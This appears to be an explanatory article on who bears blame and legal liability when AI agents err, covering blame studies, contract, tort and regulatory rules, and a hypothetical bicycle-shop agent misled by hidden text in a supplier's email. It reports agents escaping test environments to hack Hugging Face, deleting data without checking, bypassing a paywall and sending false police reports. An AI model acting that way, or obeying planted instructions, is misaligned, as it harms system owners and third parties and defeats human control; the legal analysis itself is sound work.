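| The person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | about 25 |

A person who leaves the method open gets much less blame than one who specifies it. That is reasonable if the person meant no harm, but it also benefits anyone who wants something dishonest done and avoids saying so, as many participants did in the die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues. In the two stories where one party asks for money and the other decides to hack, the hacker gets a blame rating of 94 if human and 74 if artificial, so people hold an AI to a lower standard for the same choice.

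Adding a careless developer to the story lowered the blame for the user but hardly changed the ratings of the AI. Blame for the user also fell when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. For the user who had only asked for money, it fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Different people took part in the two experiments, which may explain some of the drop, but a company may benefit from describing its agent as a long list of components.

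Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked who people blame when an AI can't be held responsible. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, taught them the legal meaning of fault, and gave each two stories of accidental harm. The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One juror assigned it 65 per cent because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first".

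The jurors then learned that an AI can't bear legal fault and divided the 100 per cent again. In one story, three of them had first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company, as if the AI were its employee. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, dividing each by 0.85, which raised the victim's share from 10 to about 12. The third raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, and cut the company's to 30.

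Some of the AI's fault went to the wrong party in 71 of 97 verdicts (73 per cent) if the company should have taken over all of it, or in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) if a proportional split is acceptable. The lower figure is safer because it doesn't depend on the view that the company should take all the fault, though it may include jurors who changed their minds between rounds. Still, in 13 of those 26 verdicts the victim ended up with extra fault, which could mean less compensation in a real case.

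The two studies seem to conflict on how readily people blame an AI. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it high blame scores, while three-quarters of the verdicts in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gave it no blame. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. The jurors in the other study had to divide 100 points among the parties, and they had also had a lesson in legal fault. Both studies used short written stories in which nobody had lost anything.

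### Back to the brake pads

Four parties could be partly to blame for the hypothetical shop's wrong order. Each party's ability to foresee, prevent and explain the error is a better guide to its responsibility than its closeness to the purchase.

| Party | Could foresee | Could have prevented it by | Can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | That some orders would be wrong and some emails dishonest | Approving the first order of any new part | Why the agent had this job and these permissions |
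| Agent builder | That emails may contain hidden instructions | Removing invisible text before the model reads it | What the agent read and did, if the log is complete |
| Model developer | Roughly how often such tricks work in tests | Training the model to resist them better, though never perfectly | How it trained and tested the model, but perhaps not this choice |
| Author of the email | That an agent might buy pads because of a false statement | Leaving the statement out | The purpose of the hidden text |

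Whoever wrote the email deserves most of the blame, because only that person set out to deceive. The others failed to stop the deception, but their failure doesn't excuse it.

The builder is next most to blame if it sold the agent to read suppliers' emails but didn't make it remove invisible text from them. The builder knew about this kind of attack, and one change to its software would have protected every shop that uses it. The developer deserves little blame for this order if it published honest figures on how often attacks succeed, and much more if it told builders that the model was immune. The owner made a smaller mistake by letting the agent buy 20 pairs of a part that nobody in the shop had tried. But the owner has to ring the customer and can't just blame the agent, because the customer never hired it.

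Suppose instead that nobody lied, and a clerk at supplier D typed the wrong model number into the price list. A careful human buyer might have ordered the same pads. The clerk made an ordinary slip and the other three took reasonable care, so perhaps nobody deserves more than mild blame. This is the closest the shop example comes to Matthias's responsibility gap. The customer still wants to know what happened, and somebody still has to bear the $330 of losses.

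## Deciding who is legally liable

The invented bicycle shop's brake pad order could lead to several legal claims. Supplier D would claim the $240 price under a contract. The customer would claim the $90 entry fee, because the shop broke its promise. If someone at supplier D wrote the hidden text to deceive buyers, that person may also have committed fraud. Each claim has its own legal test. The tests differ between countries, and most are older than AI agents.

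### Does the agent's contract bind the principal?

American lawmakers addressed liability for earlier software agents in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

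This definition covers both the shop's old program and the AI agent because it depends on the lack of human review, not on how the program makes its choices. In their official comment, the drafters wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let programs learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. They also treated an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

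Liability is harder to assign when the agent exceeds its permission. A human assistant who overspends can still bind their employer through apparent authority, but an AI agent isn't legally an agent. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, courts will probably ask whether the person or company that deployed the system authorised its conduct. Suppose a shop has paid for 50 of its agent's orders from supplier A. The supplier then has good reason to treat the next order as the shop's too. A spending limit in the agent's prompt is unlikely to change that, because the supplier never saw it. A limit in a signed mandate gives the shop's owner a better argument, because the supplier could have checked it.

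### The trades at 250 times the market price

A contract made by software can still fail if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew about it. When only programs were involved, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts, as Singapore's Court of Appeal had to in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

In April 2017, a price-quoting program run by Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, stopped working, which left very few orders in the exchange's ether market. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that was set to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if it couldn't find enough orders to calculate a market price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough security for their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the only price on offer. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which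 was about 250 times the going rate.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 could not hold them to the trades. The majority found no mistake about the terms of the trades, only a wrong assumption about how the exchange would work. The judges also considered what B2C2 had known. Since nobody had watched the trades, they looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood.

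That test relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, so that the same input always produced the same output. The program could do only what its programmer had set it up to do, so his intentions were a reasonable substitute for a human trader's knowledge.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

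### When no programmer chose the act

The *Quoine* programmer test is difficult to apply to an AI agent because nobody wrote the agent's decision beforehand. Suppose the invented shop orders 200 chains from supplier B, which sells through an AI agent. The agent writes in its log, "this customer normally buys ten, so this is probably an error", but accepts the order anyway. If a human clerk had thought that and kept quiet, supplier B could lose the contract. Under the programmer test, supplier B might keep it, because the engineers who trained the model and the firm that built the agent had never heard of the shop.

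A court could treat what the agent recorded as something supplier B knew, just as the law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn at work. But a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence, and a company could avoid having that knowledge attributed to it by not storing the reasoning. Mance's approach works better here because the court would only have to judge how a reasonable seller would have understood the order, without a theory of what a model knows.

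The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a similar idea in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which covers AI as well as fixed programs. An automated system's actions normally count as those of whoever uses it. But under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. Countries have to enact a model law before it binds anyone.

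### Air Canada's chatbot

Contract problems also arise from what an agent tells a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but did not receive the discount.

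In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It reasoned that the customer had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

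*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. The evidence didn't establish what kind of software the chatbot was, but the tribunal didn't need to know, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a person had typed it or a program had generated it.

### Who pays for harm to others?

Suppose the shop's agent orders the wrong brake pads, a mechanic fits them, and the customer crashes and breaks an arm. The customer has no contract with the agent builder or the developer, so any claim against either has to be in tort, the law covering wrongful harm outside contracts.

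| Type of claim | What the injured customer must prove | The difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind it could foresee | Showing what reasonable care required, and who failed to take it |
| Vicarious liability | An employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a tort in the course of the job | An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a tort |
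| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Showing that the software counts as a product, and that one bad choice reveals a defect |

The negligence claim against the shop is the simplest, because a competent mechanic checks that brake pads fit. If the mechanic didn't, the shop is vicariously liable for the mechanic's carelessness, and the customer may not need to mention the agent. A claim against the agent's builder is harder, because the customer would have to show that a careful builder would have included a compatibility check and that the check would have stopped this order.

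The standard of reasonable care can also change. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that what looks reasonable today may look negligent once the industry has settled on standards. A builder that doesn't guard against instructions hidden in emails has a much weaker defence now than it would have had in 2022, when few people had heard of prompt injection.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. Courts impose it for wrongs committed by people, and extending it to software that does an employee's job would mean deciding what counts as carelessness in a model. PYMNTS reports that an American court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Workday could therefore be directly liable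 alongside those employers.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for a product that leaves the factory with a fault, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. For a faulty design, many American courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. American courts have also disagreed for decades about whether software is a product or a service. Florida's attorney general is already using product liability in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

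Most mistakes by an AI agent that places orders cause only financial loss. American courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to their contract, so a customer with a broken arm has a better chance in tort than a shop that lost money.

### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products.

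An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to learn after sale. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the developer of the model inside an agent.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely. Companies can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, though countries may remove that defence in some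 cases.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The customer with the broken arm could sue the agent builder, but the invented shop couldn't use the directive to recover the price of unwanted parts. PocketOS could not have used it for its deleted database either. The EU had also planned to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

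California took a much narrower step with AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 mainly stops companies from arguing, as Air Canada did, that the agent acted by itself. The injured person still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was more at fault. A builder may therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap.

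### The shop's agent orders 100 wheels

Suppose the shop's owner approves an order for ten wheels at $60 each, or $600, but the agent enters a quantity of 100 on supplier A's order form. The order goes on the shop's monthly credit account, so the cap on the payment card doesn't stop it, and supplier A's program accepts it at once. The shop now has a bill for $6,000.

There is probably a contract, since section 14 doesn't require anyone to have read the order. The owner authorised only ten wheels, but supplier A received the order through the shop's usual account and can't see that instruction. The shop's best chance is to argue that the order was a mistake. American courts generally let a party cancel a contract over its own serious mistake if it hadn't accepted the risk of that mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

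The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a person at supplier A looked at the order. If a clerk knew that the shop had never bought more than 12 wheels and shipped 100 without calling, the shop has a good argument. If no person looked at the order, a court that followed *Quoine* would consider what supplier A's programmer knew. The shop would probably lose, because the programmer knew nothing about it. A court that followed Mance would ask whether the order would have looked wrong to a reasonable seller, and the shop might win.

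The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on errors probably doesn't help an owner whose agent made the mistake, because it covers errors by individuals. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error, as long as the person reports it promptly and returns the goods unused. An owner who personally typed an extra zero could use this rule.

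If the contract stands, the shop can ask to return the 90 extra wheels, which cost $5,400. With a 20 per cent restocking fee ($1,080) and $150 for freight, the return would cost $1,230. If the shop refuses the wheels instead, supplier A could claim its lost profit, which would be $1,350 at a margin of 25 per cent. The shop might pay nothing if it phones supplier A before the wheels leave the warehouse.

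The shop might then try to recover its loss from the agent builder. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at what the customer paid over the past year. If the shop pays $50 a month, the cap is $600, and the shop bears the other $630 even if the builder admits the fault. Suing for negligence to avoid the cap would probably fail, because the loss is purely financial.

Tort law matters if somebody gets hurt. Suppose the owner stacks the extra wheels by the door and they fall on a customer. The shop is liable if the stack was careless, and the agent's mistake is no excuse, because the owner chose where to put the wheels. The builder has a good defence, since falling wheels aren't a foreseeable result of a missing check on quantities. But the builder's $600 cap doesn't bind the customer because, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, contracts between businesses and vendors don't bind consumers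 or regulators. If a wheel collapses on the road, the customer's claim is against the wheel's manufacturer, whether the shop ordered ten wheels or 100.

### Acts that are crimes when a person intends them

Many crimes require an intention to cause harm, but liability in contract and tort usually doesn't. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

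American courts can convict a company when an employee commits a crime as part of the job, because they attribute both the employee's act and the employee's intention to the company. If an AI agent carries out the act instead, there may be no employee whose intention the courts can attribute to the company.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's computer crime unit for cybersecurity, told Johnson that he would not seek a charge under the Act as it stands. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju replied that only the first company could plead ignorance because, after several such incidents, every company knows what its agents can do.

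Kajunju's argument is strong in a negligence case, where knowing that some agents will break out is enough to require precautions. It is weaker under the hacking law, because knowing that one test in a thousand may go wrong is different from knowing that an agent is currently inside Hugging Face's servers.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a charge is more plausible. Part of the Act covers recklessly caused damage, and they argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit weaknesses and leaves it some connection to the internet. As precedent, they cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in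 which a court let a civil claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car.

But in the provision they rely on, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. Morris released a program he had written to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update, but OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a test environment. The precedents fit a company that sends an agent into someone else's system and causes more damage than it planned, which isn't what happened at Hugging Face.

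Either way, a company that reduces safeguards for a test should follow Cohen and colleagues' advice and record the risks it considered, the containment it relied on and who approved the decision.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Several plaintiffs have avoided the problem of criminal intent by suing in California's civil courts. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer crime law, which also allows civil claims. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

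LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. That may succeed, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly" under the computer crime law, and removing a defence doesn't prove that. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the computers belonged to Hugging Face, not LASST.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the hack was one of 80 known incidents. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over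 Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

California's theory fits the facts better than a hacking charge, because it targets decisions that people at OpenAI made. The warnings that its staff saw in May and June are much better evidence of what the company could foresee in July than incidents that came to light afterwards, which prove little about it.

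Four advocacy groups make claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. No court has yet ruled on whether any of these companies is liable.

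### What regulators are doing

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, doesn't need to prove criminal intent either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. He said on 25 September that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson sees human-like language about agents as a way for companies to avoid liability. Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

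Ferguson's comparison works well for the shop's wheels, since the owner told the agent to buy them. It works less well for Hugging Face, where nobody told the tool to break in. That case is more like a company leaving a dangerous machine running behind a weak fence. The company is still responsible, but for failing to fence the machine properly rather than for giving an instruction.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block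 market access, and fine providers 3%", The Next Web, August 2026). Fines go to public funds, so a company like Hugging Face would still have to sue for its own losses.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests, The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions.

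The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data about a system's intended use. An agent's accidental escape onto a stranger's live server doesn't fit that definition well, even though the agent is certainly in real-world conditions. The Commission has a stronger case for any model that was already on sale, because its provider has continuing duties to assess and reduce serious risks. If the exemption covered escapes, a company would have fewer duties for its most dangerous tests than for its finished products. That seems a poor result, though a court might decide that only lawmakers can change it.

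In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The four-part framework is voluntary and offers advice without adding new penalties.

- Organisations should assess the risks before they deploy an agent and limit its autonomy, tools and access to data.
- They should make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing duties among developers, vendors and users and choosing the points where a person must approve an action.
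- They should test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.
- They should tell users what an agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

Under the framework, organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. It creates no new right to sue, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company does. If the owner in the wheels case had followed the framework, they would have required approval for large orders on the credit account as well as on the card.

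### Is existing law enough?

Ferguson thinks so for now. Chesterman (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, argues more narrowly that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes but faces harder questions when delegation turns into loss of control. The dispute over the wheels supports this, because every step of it has an established rule, even if one of them depends on which judge in *Quoine* was right.

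The objection is that rules do little for people who can't afford to invoke them, and no shop will hire a lawyer over a $630 dispute. Ohm expects existing law to produce years of confusing cases, and told Liu that a clearer statute would be better.

Others think that developers escape liability too easily. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for those who make the models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants changes that would hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. A developer, unlike a shop owner, can improve a model for every user at once. But a developer doesn't know whether a particular shop has connected the model to a credit account with no limit, and if developers paid for all the damage, deployers would have less reason to set limits. The Hugging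 Face example is also weak evidence that developers escape liability, because OpenAI was running the models it had made.

### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Ohm urged senators to consider it where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summarized the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". He plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

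An example shows how strict liability differs from negligence. Suppose 10,000 bicycle shops use one builder's agent, and its mistakes with brake parts cause 20 injuries a year, costing an average of $10,000 each. A compatibility check would cost $50,000 a year and prevent 18 of the injuries, saving $180,000. A court would probably find the builder negligent if it left out the check. Even with the check, two riders a year would be injured. Under negligence, they would bear the $20,000 cost unless somebody else was careless. Under strict liability, the builder would pay, and could recover the money by charging each shop $2 more a year.

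Strict liability compensates people without a long argument about what care was reasonable. It also gives builders a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. But it falls on careful and careless builders alike, and a small firm might leave the market after one serious, unpreventable accident. Lawmakers would also have to choose who pays first when a developer, a builder and a deployer all contributed to the harm. Limiting strict liability to severe harm, as Ohm does, makes these drawbacks easier to justify and would leave mistaken orders to contract law.

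No company can pay out more than it owns, so strict liability does little about a disaster that would bankrupt the defendant. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed compulsory insurance, along with extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been disasters. Insurers can also demand safeguards before they sell a policy. But to set a price they need to know how often agents fail, and they can't work that out from the incident databases. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

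### Dogs, wolves and legal persons

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose making liability depend on how dangerous an AI system is and whether anyone can be held to account for it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that they took the idea from medieval English law on animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and its owner compensates anyone it harms. A high-risk system with an owner, such as software that ranks emergency patients, is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems with no owner, such as a freely copied model, are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which medieval communities set out to eliminate.

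The invented shop's agent would be a Pomeranian. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had an owner, but he couldn't identify them, so to him it looked more like a fox. This is a weakness in the scheme, because an owner can make a dog look like a fox by staying anonymous. Farrar presents the Hugging Face agents as a version of the wolf scenario, but their owner, OpenAI, was known and had plenty of money. Treating them as wolves would give OpenAI an excuse that the owner of a pit bull would not have.

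The most radical proposal would give agents legal duties. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents to obey certain laws, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal orders. They argue that an agent can have duties without having rights or being a legal person. This would help with the intent problem, because a court could consider whether the agent broke the law without first finding a guilty employee.

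Full legal personhood would let an agent own money, sign contracts in its own name and pay damages, much as a company does. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never adopted it.

The main objection to giving agents legal personhood is that it would shield the people behind them from liability. If a builder gave each agent $1,000 and the legal status of a company, someone with $10,000 of injuries could recover only $1,000. Lawmakers could require more capital or insurance, but people would then still be paying, and the agent's legal status would add little. Imposing duties on agents without making them legal persons avoids this problem, provided that the penalty for a breach falls on the developer, builder or deployer who could have prevented it.
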